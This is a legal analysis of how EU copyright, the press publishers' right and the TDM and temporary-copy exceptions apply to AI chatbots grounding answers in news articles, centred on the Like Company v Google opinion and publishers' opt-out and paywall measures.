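Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that publishers would depend on companies to honour the opt-out signal. The AI Act makes this less true in the EU than elsewhere. Most of the largest American and European model developers have also signed a code of practice under the Act that commits them to follow machine-readable preferences.

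The signal does not govern grounding because its specification covers only training. The IETF's working group has made progress on a definition of AI training and has mostly agreed on one for search. Cooper reports that it is still arguing about grounding and other uses of a model after training. She regards the signal's lack of a search preference as a missed opportunity, since the two companies that dominate web search support the signal and could have made "search yes, training no" easy to declare.

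Google's plans go further than the specification. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes John Mueller of Google as saying that Google will treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has a specific rule for that token. A publisher that uses the signal to refuse training will therefore also refuse grounding in Gemini. Cornelißen's comment that the signal does not help with grounding is correct for the specification but not for Google's planned implementation. Microsoft will keep the two uses separate and add its own grounding preference, which publishers can set for each page. If they do nothing, Microsoft will assume they allow grounding.

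### A publisher that wants search traffic but no chatbot use

Suppose a publisher runs a free news site funded by advertising. It wants its articles to appear in ordinary Google and Bing results, but it doesn't want anyone to train a model on them or use them to write AI answers. Each available tool achieves only part of this.

| Tool | Keeps ordinary search results? | Refuses training? | Refuses use in AI answers? |
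|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot | No, the site may drop out of Google | Largely, at Google | Largely, at Google |
| Refuse Google-Extended | Yes | Gemini models | Gemini apps and Vertex AI, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode |
| Opt out in Search Console | Yes | No | AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini apps |
| Shared training signal, once live | Yes | Participating companies | Gemini apps and Vertex AI only |
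| Microsoft's grounding preference, from February 2027 | Yes | No | Microsoft's products, such as Copilot |
| Refuse OpenAI's named crawlers | Yes | OpenAI's models | ChatGPT, where it fetches pages itself |

This publisher should allow the search crawlers, block Google-Extended and use the Search Console setting. From 2027 it can add the shared signal and Microsoft's preference. It also has to name each of the other chatbot companies' crawlers, and some companies have several. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search in ChatGPT and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks it to open. A site that blocks only GPTBot has opted out of training but may still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

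The tools come close to giving the publisher what it wants from the largest companies, but none lets it tell every company at once that it allows search but not chatbots. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, has proposed a robots.txt line called Content-Signal that could do this. The line has separate values for search, AI input (which includes grounding) and AI training. The Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet has set them to yes, no and no, which is what the publisher in this example wants. But the line appears on only 21 of 502 publishers' sites, according to *robots.txt — Content-Signal* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, and it has an effect only if a crawler's operator chooses to support it. Google's software discards robots.txt lines that it does not recognise, according to Sasson.

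None of these tools can remove articles from models that companies have already trained. A publisher also cannot use them to control a copy of its article on someone else's site, because each host has its own robots.txt.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well the tools work. Rijo reports that the marketing software company BuzzStream found that 92.3 per cent of leading news sites that block Google-Extended still appeared in AI citations. This does not show that Google ignores the token, because the figure combines citations in Gemini with those in ChatGPT, AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the token does not govern.

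### Google's implied consent argument

A publisher that has used none of these tools still has its exclusive rights, unless leaving a website open amounts to permission. Google argues that publishers implicitly license freely accessible articles for use in a chatbot. The argument matters a great deal for a free site like balatonkornyeke.hu. Consent would also be a broader defence than the TDM exception, which covers only copying.

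Courts have accepted similar arguments about search engines. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an artist who put pictures on her website without blocking search engines had consented to Google showing thumbnails of them. Google could argue that grounding extends the same practice and that publishers can object in robots.txt.

Szpunar deals with implied consent under its own heading and rejects the argument. At point 227, which Schrepel quotes, he says that the bots that scrape websites for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index them for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher that blocks them may therefore affect how its site appears in search engines. If it leaves the site open, this may only mean that it wants people to find its articles through a search engine. Google's own account of its crawling supports the factual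 premise, since the company says that it may use the data from one crawl several times to avoid repeat requests. (Schrepel accepts the premise too, but argues that it undermines what Szpunar later says about publishers' bargaining power.)

The Court's earlier case law also makes implied consent difficult to prove. In *Soulier and Doke*, a 2016 case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, it held that an author's consent can be implicit, but only if the author actually knows about the future use and how to prohibit it. Like Company would hardly have met that condition when it published the dolphin article on 21 July 2023, because Google did not announce Google-Extended until 28 September. Even then, the documentation mentioned grounding only for Vertex AI. Google added grounding in the Gemini apps to the description in April 2025, almost a year after the period covered by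 Like Company's claim ended. It presented the change as a clarification, so the token may already have applied to grounding in those apps, but a publisher could not have been sure of this from the earlier description.

Google has a better argument about the present. Point 227 of Szpunar's opinion concerns publishers who block bots, and the Google-Extended token does not block any. A publisher can now use the token to refuse grounding in Gemini without losing its place in Google's search results, so fear of losing that place no longer explains why it doesn't use the token. A publisher that already uses the token for other parts of its site also cannot easily claim it did not know about it.

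Still, doing nothing is weak evidence of consent. In December 2025, 46 of 100 leading British and American news sites refused Google-Extended, according to BuzzStream figures in Rijo's article. On Google's argument, the other 54 had licensed their articles to Gemini for free, even if they had never considered doing so. Refusal may also reduce a site's traffic, even when it doesn't affect search ranking. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers, including through Google-Extended, lost about 7 per cent of their weekly visits within six weeks.

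Article 4(3) gives a further reason to reject Google's argument. Copyright normally requires users to ask permission first. For text and data mining, the EU legislature expressly reversed that rule, subject to conditions, and required rightholders to object if they want to prevent it. If an open website were a licence for automated use, developers would have had much less need for the exception. A court that inferred consent from a publisher's silence would create a second opt-out system for chatbots without those conditions.

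## Which copies does grounding make, and when are they allowed?

If leaving a website open does not amount to consent, Google needs another legal basis for its chatbot to copy articles to answer questions. Its fallback defences are the TDM exception and the exception for temporary copies in Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive. How well they work depends on which copies grounding makes and how long Google keeps them.

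### The copies behind one answer

In a Google-funded paper, Bonadio and Guadamuz give a further reason to think that grounding produced the answer to the request for a summary of the dolphin article. The first Gemini model's training data ended in February 2023, five months before the article appeared. The paper bases its description of grounding on what Google had published about Gemini by 2025, so the 2023 service may have differed in detail.

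The chatbot first puts the user's request and any earlier conversation into the context window, the text the model can work with at one time. The context window does not yet contain a copy of the article, unless the user has pasted it in.

The model then writes one or more search queries and sends them to Google Search, which compares them with an index of pages that Googlebot collected earlier. Google may therefore hold a copy of the article before anyone asks about it.

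Next, the service needs the article's text. It can fetch the page from the publisher's server at that moment, which creates a new copy in the memory of Google's server. Or it can read a copy that Google stored earlier, which avoids another visit to the publisher's site.

A long page may contain more text than the model needs, so the service splits it into passages and selects the most relevant. It often does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. An article of 579 words might be given to the model whole.

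The service adds the selected text to the context window and instructs the model to base its answer on that text. The model receives the text as tokens, but software can turn those tokens back into the same words, so the passage in the context window is still a copy. The model then generates its answer token by token, and the service displays it to the user.

| Step | Possible copy of the article | How long it may last |
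|---|---|---|
| Request | None, unless the user pastes the text | Not applicable |
| Search | The page Google stored after an earlier crawl | Until Google replaces or deletes it, possibly for months |
| Fetching the page live | The full text in a server's memory | Seconds, unless the service saves it |
| Splitting and selecting | Passages, and the embeddings made from them | Seconds, or much longer if the service keeps them for later queries |
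| Model's input | The selected passages, as tokens | Until the answer is complete, or for the rest of the conversation |
| Answer | Any wording that the answer repeats | As long as the service or the user keeps the conversation |

Szpunar calls the copies made on the way to the answer "technical reproductions" and finds that grounding may involve them.

The main argument about training in Bonadio's paper is that it is not reproduction, because a model's parameters record statistical patterns rather than an author's wording. This helps Google little with grounding, where the service gives the model the wording itself. The paper also reads *Infopaq*, the case about eleven-word extracts, as being about making copies, not merely processing a text. On that reading, a passage in the context window is a reproduction if it is long and original enough for the law to protect it.

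Embeddings are harder to classify as copies, because nobody can simply read the article back from them. A publisher will rarely need to prove that they are copies, though, since the service has to hold a copy of the passage before it can calculate the embedding, and again when it gives the text to the model.

The Hungarian court did not mention any of these copies in its questions, so it may have to establish how Google's system worked in 2023 and 2024 before it can apply the Court of Justice's answer.

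### Why grounding is an online use

Szpunar thinks that grounding, unlike training, is an "online use" of a press publication, so the press publishers' right applies to it.

Grounding differs in when the service uses the article and who receives the result. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the opinion, the chatbot retrieves the article from the publisher's website, reuses it to generate an answer and provides that answer to the user. This all happens online in response to the user's question.

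This interpretation also fits the history of the right. Recital 54 of the CDSM Directive cites news aggregators and media monitoring services, which earn money by reusing press publications, as examples of the new services that made the right necessary. A chatbot that searches today's newspapers and reports what they contain does much the same thing. Even Bonadio, who supports Google on most points, accepts that Article 15 applies to chatbots such as Gemini.

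Szpunar presumes that Gemini used Like Company's articles to answer users, and he finds this use "not manifestly free" under Article 15(1) when explaining why questions 1 and 4 are admissible. This threshold is low. Article 15(1) exempts hyperlinks, very short extracts, and private or non-commercial uses by individual users, so a use that is not manifestly free may still turn out to be lawful. As Cornelißen puts it, the publishers' right applies to grounding, but grounding does not automatically infringe it.

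Szpunar does not consider territoriality an obstacle here, and Google's position makes that view easier to accept. According to Guadamuz, Google told the judges that Hungarian law could apply to a chatbot's output, but not to training that took place elsewhere.

The location of the technical copies is a harder issue, because Google may make them on a server outside the EU. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar*, a 2012 case about the separate right in databases, the Court held that a company that sends data from a server in one country to a user in another can infringe that right in the user's country if it targets the public there. That reasoning fits an answer displayed in Budapest better than a copy that never leaves a data centre in Ohio, so a publisher has a stronger case complaining about the whole service than about the stored copy alone.

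Guadamuz feared that Advocate General Szpunar would not analyse training and grounding separately. At the hearing, Szpunar cited *Acacia*, a case about designs, and suggested that a court might have to consider all the acts leading to an infringement together to decide where the damage occurred. Google's counsel replied that copyright consists of separate rights, which a court must analyse individually. Guadamuz agreed, and warned that courts might otherwise treat every use of a model as an extension of its training, whether or not the output reproduced anything.

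He also complained that Szpunar had at some point used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably. The complaint is partly unfair, since grounding and RAG are the same technique, but confusing either with training would be a mistake.

The opinion does not make that mistake. Szpunar discusses training and grounding in separate parts and considers territoriality separately in each.

### When the opinion allows the copies

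In his heading on the technical reproductions, Szpunar calls them "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances. According to the press release, two factors decide whether a chatbot's use of an article falls within the reproduction right: whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, and whether its answer recognisably reuses the form of expression to the point of replacing the original.

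Under this approach, Google doesn't need the publisher's permission to retrieve a freely accessible article about the dolphins, hold it in memory and tell the user in new words what Kozsó plans. But if the chatbot got past a paywall to reach the article, the publisher could object even to an answer that contained only facts.

Whether a copy is allowed can therefore depend on what happens after Google makes it. The service loads an article before the model writes anything. If the model then reports the facts in its own words, the use needs no permission, but if it retells the story in the journalist's words, the initial copy becomes part of a use that does need permission. Copyright exceptions often depend on what a copy is for.

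The press release presents the two factors as limits on the reproduction right. It does not link the permitted cases to either of Google's exceptions, and it mentions the TDM exception only in connection with training. The second factor fits this presentation well, since the right protects a form of expression and not facts. The first factor, lawful access, fits less easily. Copying an article reproduces it whether or not the person copying had lawful access, and such access is normally a condition of an exception rather than part of the definition of a reproduction.

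The legal basis has practical consequences for publishers:

- If the free copies fall outside the reproduction right, Google needs no exception, and a rights reservation makes no difference.
- If Article 4 of the CDSM Directive permits them, a publisher can prevent them by reserving its rights.
- If Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive permits them, a reservation does not help the publisher, but Google may not keep the copies for long.

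The InfoSoc Directive provides a serious objection to placing technical copies entirely outside the reproduction right. Article 2 expressly covers temporary copies, and Article 5(1) would have little purpose if brief copies inside a computer were not reproductions.

Another Advocate General, Nicholas Emiliou, took a similar view in *Austro-Mechana* (C-579/24) of the copies that platforms keep of videos and music their users upload. He considered it irrelevant in principle that such a copy is merely incidental to making the content available (Rosati, 2026, *AG Emiliou advises CJEU to rule that OCSSPs' authorization under Article 17*). Rosati agrees, and thinks Emiliou's reasoning offers useful guidance for the debate about AI training.

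The Court seems to have been less strict. APA-OTS's *EuGH-Urteil schwächt Rechte der Kunstschaffenden in Europa* (2026), a protest by the Austrian collecting society AKM, describes a recent judgment, apparently in the same case. According to AKM, the Court treats the platform's copy as part of communicating the content to the public, so the platform needs no separate licence for it. AKM is not a neutral source, since it expects its members to lose royalties. The judgment also concerns platforms for user uploads, which have special rules. But the judgment suggests that the Court may be willing to assess a technical copy together with the use it serves, which would make Szpunar's second factor easier to accept.

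### The exception for temporary copies

Article 15(3) of the CDSM Directive extends the exceptions in Article 5 of the InfoSoc Directive to the press publishers' right, so Google can invoke Article 5(1) against Like Company. That exception has five conditions:

1. The copy is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its sole purpose is to enable either a transmission in a network between third parties by an intermediary, or a lawful use.
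5. It has no independent economic significance.

A copy must meet all five conditions, which the Court interprets strictly because they allow an exception to a general rule. It must also satisfy the three-step test. A chatbot that writes an answer does more than relay a message between other people, so Google would have to show a lawful use to meet the fourth condition.

Two cases about media monitoring, the business of finding news articles for paying customers, show how the conditions work.

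Infopaq, a Danish company, scanned newspapers, converted the images into text and searched the text for its customers' keywords. It saved each keyword with the five words before and after it, and printed the result. In 2009 the Court held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process requires and the process then deletes it automatically. The printout failed this test because it would exist until someone chose to destroy the paper.

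The Court's second ruling in the same dispute, in 2012, is more useful to Google. Infopaq had argued that its scans helped people write summaries of articles. The Court noted that neither EU law nor, according to the parties, Danish law restricted writing such summaries. Copies made for that purpose could therefore serve a lawful use, even though the newspapers had not agreed to it. Infopaq's process is close to grounding, except that in grounding a model writes the summary.

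Publishers could also rely on the second ruling, under which a temporary copy has independent economic significance if it produces a profit beyond that from the lawful use, or if the copying changes the work.

*Public Relations Consultants Association v Newspaper Licensing Agency* (C-360/13), usually called *Meltwater*, concerned a service that sent its customers reports on online news. Meltwater had accepted that it needed a licence to provide the service. The parties disputed whether its customers also needed one to view web pages, because a browser copies each page to the screen and usually to a cache on the computer's hard disk, which makes the page quicker to reopen.

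In 2014 the Court held that readers did not need permission for the copies that browsing makes on their screens and in their caches. The on-screen copy disappears when the reader leaves the page. The cached copy may last longer, but newer content normally replaces it automatically, and it is incidental to browsing because it has no existence or purpose of its own. The website's publisher had already made the page available to these readers, so the Court saw no reason to make them get a second authorisation.

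### A fleeting copy and a stored copy

Suppose Gemini fetches the dolphin article when the user asks about it, places the text in the context window and deletes it when the answer is complete. This copy meets the first three conditions fairly easily. It lasts for seconds, the service deletes it automatically, and the model could not base an answer on the article without it.

If the answer contains only facts, Google also has a good argument that the copy enables a lawful use, since the second *Infopaq* ruling accepted summaries as such a use. The argument fails if the answer copies enough of the journalist's wording to require permission, and it probably also fails if access to the text was unlawful. In *Stichting Brein v Wullems*, a 2017 case about a media player sold for watching pirated films, the Court refused to apply Article 5(1) to the temporary copies that users made by streaming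 from unlicensed sites. For fleeting copies, Article 5(1) therefore produces much the same result as Szpunar's two factors.

Publishers will concentrate on the fifth condition, because Gemini is a commercial service and the copy enables it to give an answer that may replace a visit to the publisher's website. But the test is whether the copy has a value separate from the use it enables, and a passage that disappears after a few seconds has hardly any. Google can reasonably say that the value lies in the answer. Splitting an article into passages does not obviously change the work either, because each passage keeps its wording.

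A better argument for publishers is that *Meltwater* protected readers, not the company that supplied them with news. Google is in the position of the monitoring service, which had accepted that it needed a licence. The British court also asked only about the first three conditions, so the ruling is weak authority on lawful use and economic significance. Google would have to rely on *Infopaq* for those two conditions, but the summaries in that case were written by people. A court might hesitate to extend *Infopaq* to a machine that writes summaries for millions of users, particularly when applying the three-step test.

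Suppose instead that Google keeps the whole article on its servers for three months and reads it whenever someone asks about dolphins. That copy is not transient, even though Google will eventually delete it, because it survives long after each answer is complete. Emiliou thought that platforms' server copies of user uploads failed the first condition because they were not temporary at all. Google could argue that a news page it regularly replaces is different.

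Google's store has little in common with the browser cache in *Meltwater* beyond the name, though Google could also rely on that comparison. A browser saves a page that its user has already visited, mainly for that user's convenience, whereas Google's copy exists before the question is asked and can be used to answer any number of people who have never opened the publisher's site. Google has said that it may reuse the data from one crawl to avoid repeat requests, so the copy may not have the single purpose that the fourth condition requires. The copy also has some economic value of its own, because it saves Google the cost of fetching the page again. It therefore probably fails Article 5(1), even if every answer based on it contains only facts.

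Conversation histories fall in between. Keeping a retrieved passage in the context window for follow-up questions seems acceptable if the service deletes it when the conversation ends. If the service keeps the passage until the user deletes the chat, the copy begins to resemble the printout in Infopaq, because its deletion depends on a person's decision.

Article 5(1) therefore gives chatbot providers a reason to fetch fresh copies of articles and delete them promptly. This uses more computing time and sends more automated traffic to publishers' servers, which publishers may not welcome.

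### Does Article 4 cover grounding?

The TDM exception in Article 4 would help Google most where it stores articles, because copies made under it need not be transient. According to Recital 18 of the CDSM Directive, the legislature added the exception partly because some copies made for mining do not meet every condition of Article 5(1).

Szpunar thinks Article 4 covers training, but that does not settle whether it also covers grounding. The broad definition of text and data mining favours Google. A grounding system automatically compares passages with a query, ranks them and produces an answer, which is information in the ordinary sense. The definition does not require a large collection of texts.

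The best reply is that grounding analyses text for a different purpose. Mining usually produces information that no single text contains, such as a trend across thousands of articles. Someone who asks Gemini to summarise a named article wants to know what that article contains. The system analyses text mainly to find the right passages, then passes on their content. The Munich court's distinction in *GEMA v OpenAI* between analysing a text and holding the text itself would support a publisher here, although that case concerned memorised lyrics rather than grounding.

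The answer may depend on what the user asks. If someone asks how ticket prices at Lake Balaton's beaches have changed since 2020, and the chatbot extracts the prices from twenty articles and works out the trend, that is text and data mining on almost any reading. A request to summarize the dolphin article is close to the opposite extreme. A court could hold that Article 4 covers the first use and not the second, but a provider would struggle to follow that rule if it stored articles before knowing what users would ask.

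Even a broad reading of Article 4 would not give Google a complete defence, because the exception covers only copying and does not apply when a rightholder has validly reserved its rights. Google could hardly rely on it for copies it made to ground Gemini's answers after a publisher had refused that use through the Google-Extended token.

That refusal would not remove the defence under Article 5(1), which has no opt-out. Recital 9 of the CDSM Directive confirms that this older exception still applies to text and data mining that needs only the temporary copies it permits. If Google ignored the token, kept a copy of an open article for a few seconds and reported only its facts, the publisher might have no claim over the copy, despite having refused grounding as clearly as Google's system allows. Google says it honours the token, but another chatbot provider might not, and the publisher would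 then have to block access to the page.

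## Why can scraping behind a paywall breach press rights?

A barrier such as a paywall can give a publisher a legal claim as well as a practical defence, because a chatbot that bypasses it may infringe the press publishers' right whatever it then tells the user. According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Advocate General proposes that a chatbot's use of an article can fall within the reproduction right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing effective technical measures designed to restrict access or scraping.

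Schrepel, who indexed every point of the opinion, reads it as requiring a publisher to prove either unlawful access or an answer that recognisably reuses the article's form of expression. Rijo and Cornelißen read it the same way. The press release leaves some room for the view that a publisher must prove both, but the first reading makes better sense of the proposal. If both were required, a chatbot could bypass any paywall without breaching press rights, as long as it paraphrased the articles.

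### Why the wording of the answer is irrelevant

Suppose a regional newspaper reports, for subscribers only, that a mayor gave a building contract to his brother's firm. A chatbot gets past the paywall and tells a user, in its own words, who received the contract and how much it was worth. The answer contains only facts, which anyone may repeat. But to write it, the service had to load the article, which made a technical reproduction of the journalist's full text. The publisher's claim concerns this copy, which is far more than a very short extract.

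The newspaper can object only to how a particular chatbot obtained the text, so it does not gain a monopoly on the story. A rival journalist can subscribe, read the article and report the same facts on an open page, and a chatbot can then repeat them from there.

Such a claim is hard to prove because an answer made up of facts doesn't show where they came from, and a detail first published behind a paywall may be on several free sites within hours. A publisher would need its own server logs, evidence from the chatbot's provider, or a sign such as an error that appears only in the subscriber version.

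According to Schrepel's summary, the Advocate General's justification at point 234 is that chatbots that circumvent access restrictions threaten publishers and add little value. Readers of a paywalled newspaper are often paying for facts, such as the result of an investigation. A chatbot answer that gives away those facts can replace a subscription without copying a single sentence, so a test based only on wording would miss the harm.

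The claim about value is more debatable. People pay for subscriber articles because they want the information, so a free summary is worth something to the user. The claim is more convincing if it means that the chatbot adds little to what the publisher already offers. At point 233, the Advocate General accepts that chatbot answers may create synergy with the press rather than replace it. For example, an answer based on an open article might bring the site a reader, whereas one based on a paywalled article mostly gives away what the site is trying to sell.

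### What counts as lawful access

Article 4(1) of the CDSM Directive limits the text and data mining exception to "lawfully accessible" works (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). A provider that gets past a paywall therefore cannot rely on the exception, even if it covers grounding, which is doubtful.

Under Recital 14 of the directive, lawful access includes access to content that is freely available online, content under an open access policy, and content available to a person through a contract such as a subscription or by other lawful means. For instance, if a university subscribes to a journal, the researchers covered by the subscription have lawful access.

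That recital mainly concerns the research exception in Article 3, which refers to works to which the research organisation itself has lawful access. Article 4 uses a slightly different phrase, "lawfully accessible", so a chatbot provider could argue that it covers a newspaper's subscriber articles because anyone can buy a subscription. Recital 18 is a good answer to this argument. Under that recital, the Article 4 exception should apply only where the beneficiary accesses the work lawfully, so a court has to ask how this provider obtained the article.

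Szpunar excludes circumvention and plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites, when discussing training. But Article 4 uses the same words for every kind of mining, so the exclusion should also apply to any grounding the article covers.

The Court has also required a lawful source where the legislation doesn't mention one. In *ACI Adam*, a 2014 case about Dutch levies on blank discs, it held that the private copying exception does not cover copies from unlawful sources. It later refused to apply the Article 5(1) exception to streaming from pirate sites. Together, these rulings suggest that a provider would struggle to find any exception for copying an article it had no right to access.

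### The law on technical measures

Article 6(1) of the InfoSoc Directive requires member states to provide adequate legal protection against anyone who circumvents an effective technological measure and knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so. Article 15(3) of the CDSM Directive applies Articles 5 to 8 of the InfoSoc Directive to the press publishers' right, so Article 6 protects a newspaper's paywall itself, just as it protects the encryption on a film.

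A newspaper may therefore have two claims against the same chatbot provider, one for circumventing the paywall and one for copying the article. The circumvention claim depends on what the provider knew or should have known, but the copying claim, which rests on the reproduction right, does not.

Article 6(3) defines a technological measure as any technology, device or component that, in its normal operation, is designed to prevent or restrict acts that the rightholder has not authorised. The measure is "effective" if the rightholder controls use of the work through an access control or a protection process, such as encryption, that achieves the protection objective. A measure can still achieve that objective even if someone has bypassed it. Otherwise, the law would protect only barriers that nobody had ever bypassed, which need legal protection least.

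A provider also can't justify circumvention by saying that an exception entitled it to the press article. Where a barrier prevents someone from using the TDM exception, Article 7(2) of the CDSM Directive requires member states to ensure that rightholders provide a way to use it, but only for people who already have legal access to the work. It does not allow those people to break the barrier.

The press publishers' right lasts for two years, counted from 1 January after publication, so it no longer covers older articles in the archives that many newspapers charge for. If a chatbot gets past a paywall to read an article from 2021, the publisher has no claim under Article 15 and has to rely on copyright, which it may not have acquired from the journalist.

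### Access restrictions in the cases on links and frames

The Court had given access restrictions a similar role before chatbots existed, in cases about communication to the public.

In *Svensson* (C-466/12), Swedish journalists sued a company whose website linked to their articles, which were free to read on a newspaper's site. In 2014 the Court held that the links needed no permission, because the newspaper had already made the articles available to all internet users and the links reached no new public. It added that a link would need permission if it let people get round restrictions that limited an article to the site's subscribers, because those people would be a new public that the rightholder had not taken into account.

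*VG Bild-Kunst* (C-392/19) is closer to the blocking of bots. VG Bild-Kunst, a German collecting society for visual artists, was negotiating a licence with the foundation that runs the German Digital Library. It wanted the library to take technical measures against framing, where one website displays another site's image inside its own page. In 2021 the Court held that framing an openly available image is a communication to the public if it circumvents measures against framing that the rightholder has adopted or imposed.

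Anyone could still visit the library's site and look at the pictures, so the measures restricted how the pictures could be used rather than how many people could see them. A bot block on a free news site works much the same way, since people can read the page but automated programs can't fetch it. The judgment therefore supports Szpunar's decision to include barriers against scraping as well as against readers.

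The Court also held in *VG Bild-Kunst* that a rightholder must use effective technological measures to limit its consent to framing, so a sentence on the website forbidding frames would not be enough. The Court reasoned that without such measures, internet users, and individuals in particular, might find it difficult to tell whether the rightholder objected.

Neither *Svensson* nor *VG Bild-Kunst* decides whether scraping is a reproduction. Those cases concerned linking and framing, which need not involve any copy on the linking site's server, and the Court asked which public the rightholder had in mind. The reproduction right applies to a copy even if no public ever sees it. The two judgments are good evidence that the Court respects the limits a publisher sets by technical means, but Szpunar's proposal extends that idea to the reproduction right.

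### How strong a barrier has to be

Every website's defences have weaknesses, so a rule about "effective" measures needs a standard for effectiveness. The most recent guidance is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 9 July 2026 in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting and Others* (C-788/24), which interprets the definition in Article 6(3).

The Anne Frank Stichting, which maintains the Anne Frank House, had worked with two other organisations to publish a scholarly edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts on a free Belgian website. Copyright in the manuscripts had expired in Belgium, but parts of them remain in copyright in the Netherlands until 2037. The website used geo-blocking, which refuses visitors according to the country they connect from. The Anne Frank Fonds, a separate organisation that holds the copyright, sued because Dutch readers could still reach the site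 through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

The Malta Independent's *Copyright without digital borders* (2026) explains that if the mere possibility of circumvention had been decisive, a publisher might have had to withhold a work from the whole EU because of copyright in one member state. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos had made a similar argument in January. Veliscu's *Anne Frank Fonds Case* (2026) reports his view that restrictions such as geo-blocking would be useless if every communication that a VPN user could reach counted as global. Veliscu also complained that Rantos had not said how sophisticated the blocking must be.

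The judges partly answered that complaint. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), a geo-block can be effective if it is state of the art, even though a VPN can get round it. De Brauw's *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026), an account by the law firm that represented the website's publishers, sets out the proportionality test behind this. A court considers whether the measure is suitable for its purpose, whether a less restrictive one would give comparable protection, and the cost and practicality of different types of measure. It must also consider technological developments and ways the measure could be circumvented.

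The website also asked visitors to confirm that they were in a country where the manuscripts were out of copyright. According to De Brauw, the Court held that this second check was not an effective measure because it depended entirely on visitors answering honestly.

The Anne Frank website used its barrier to stay within the law, whereas a newspaper would use its paywall to show that someone else had broken the law. A court might be more cautious about applying a generous standard when it would make another company liable. But the definition in Article 6(3) is the same in both cases, and if the Court applies it consistently, a newspaper doesn't need an unbreakable paywall. Taking cost into account should help small publishers, although it's not clear how little a local news site can spend and still call its barrier state of the art.

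The Court also held that a VPN provider is not responsible for the communication if the geo-block proves ineffective. A chatbot provider could not easily rely on this defence, because a grounding service fetches the article and uses it, whereas a VPN provider does not itself give users the protected work.

### Five kinds of page

Publishers protect their pages in different ways, and Szpunar's proposal gives a clearer answer for some than for others.

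| Page | How it works | What the proposal implies | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open page | Anyone can fetch the article | Access is lawful, so the wording of the answer decides | Little, as far as access is concerned |
| Hard paywall | Only paying subscribers receive the full text | Circumvention is unlawful access | Whether a provider may use a subscription to answer other people |
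| Metered paywall | Each reader gets some free articles and then has to pay | Circumvention is unlawful access if the meter is effective | Whether a meter is effective, and how to count a chatbot's free articles |
| Bot block | People can read the page, but the site refuses automated requests | Circumvention is unlawful access if the block is effective | How reliable the block must be |
| Robots.txt alone | A file asks crawlers to stay away but does not stop them | The file can reserve rights against mining | Whether ignoring it is also unlawful access |

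Access to an open page is lawful, although the publisher keeps its right over how a chatbot reuses the article.

A hard paywall is the clearest case because the publisher has restricted the article to subscribers, as in the *Svensson* example, and the press release describes a paywall as an effective measure.

A metered paywall is harder to classify because the publisher wants new readers to see some articles for free. If a chatbot fetches one article within the free allowance, it arguably hasn't circumvented anything. But a chatbot may fetch articles for thousands of people. Google could argue that each user has an allowance and that the chatbot only reads on the user's behalf. The publisher could reply that the chatbot is a single visitor that has already used up its allowance. The publisher has the better argument where the service keeps the article and reuses it for other users, because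 it is then no longer reading for one person.

Some people will always read more than a publisher's meter is meant to allow. After *Anne Frank Fonds*, this doesn't by itself make the meter ineffective, though a court would still have to decide what the meter is for. If it is meant to persuade regular readers to pay, it may do so while letting many occasional readers through. But a publisher that chose a loose meter to attract visitors may find it harder to describe it as protection against copying.

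Szpunar's formula covers bot blocks because it refers to scraping as well as access, but these blocks vary widely in quality. A block that relies only on the name a crawler gives depends on an honest answer, as does the question on the Anne Frank website. A block that also checks for other signs of automated traffic is more likely to count as effective.

Robots.txt is the most difficult case. Szpunar's wording gives publishers some support. When discussing implied consent at point 227, he refers to "a protocol such as 'Robots.txt' or other measures designed to block those bots", which seems to put the file in the same category as real blocks. The concern about certainty in *VG Bild-Kunst* is also weaker here, because a company that runs a crawler can read robots.txt automatically, while an individual may not know whether an artist objects to framing.

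Even so, the robots.txt file alone is probably not an effective technical measure, because it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. The question about the Anne Frank website had the same defect. In December 2025, an American court applying the equivalent American rule compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, and rejected Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented a technological measure by ignoring it.

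The structure of the EU rules also suggests that ignoring robots.txt does not by itself make access unlawful. A reservation of rights removes the TDM exception but not the one for temporary copies. If ignoring robots.txt made access unlawful, the same file would in practice defeat both exceptions, and the legislature's choice to attach an opt-out to only one of them would have little effect. A publisher that wants to argue that access was unlawful should therefore add a barrier that blocks the request.

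### Subscriptions and copies elsewhere

The press release says that access may be unlawful "in particular" through circumvention, which implies that it may also be unlawful in other ways. Several common situations involve no circumvention.

Suppose a chatbot provider buys an ordinary newspaper subscription and uses it to answer questions from the public. The login works as the publisher intended. Recital 14 treats a subscription as a form of lawful access, but an ordinary one covers a single reader, and using it to answer a million people goes well beyond what the publisher sold. The provider could cite *VG Bild-Kunst*, in which the Court accepted only technical limits on consent. But that case concerned pictures open to everyone, whose viewers had agreed to no terms. A subscriber has accepted a contract and can read its terms, so a court has good reason to take the contract into account.

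The argument for lawful access is stronger if the user holds the subscription. Someone who pays for a newspaper and asks a chatbot to summarise the article on her screen is entitled to read it. The provider's server still makes a copy, and Article 15(1) exempts private use by individual users but not commercial use by the provider. However, the second *Infopaq* ruling allowed temporary copies made to help people write summaries, which would give the provider a reasonable defence if the provider deleted the text promptly.

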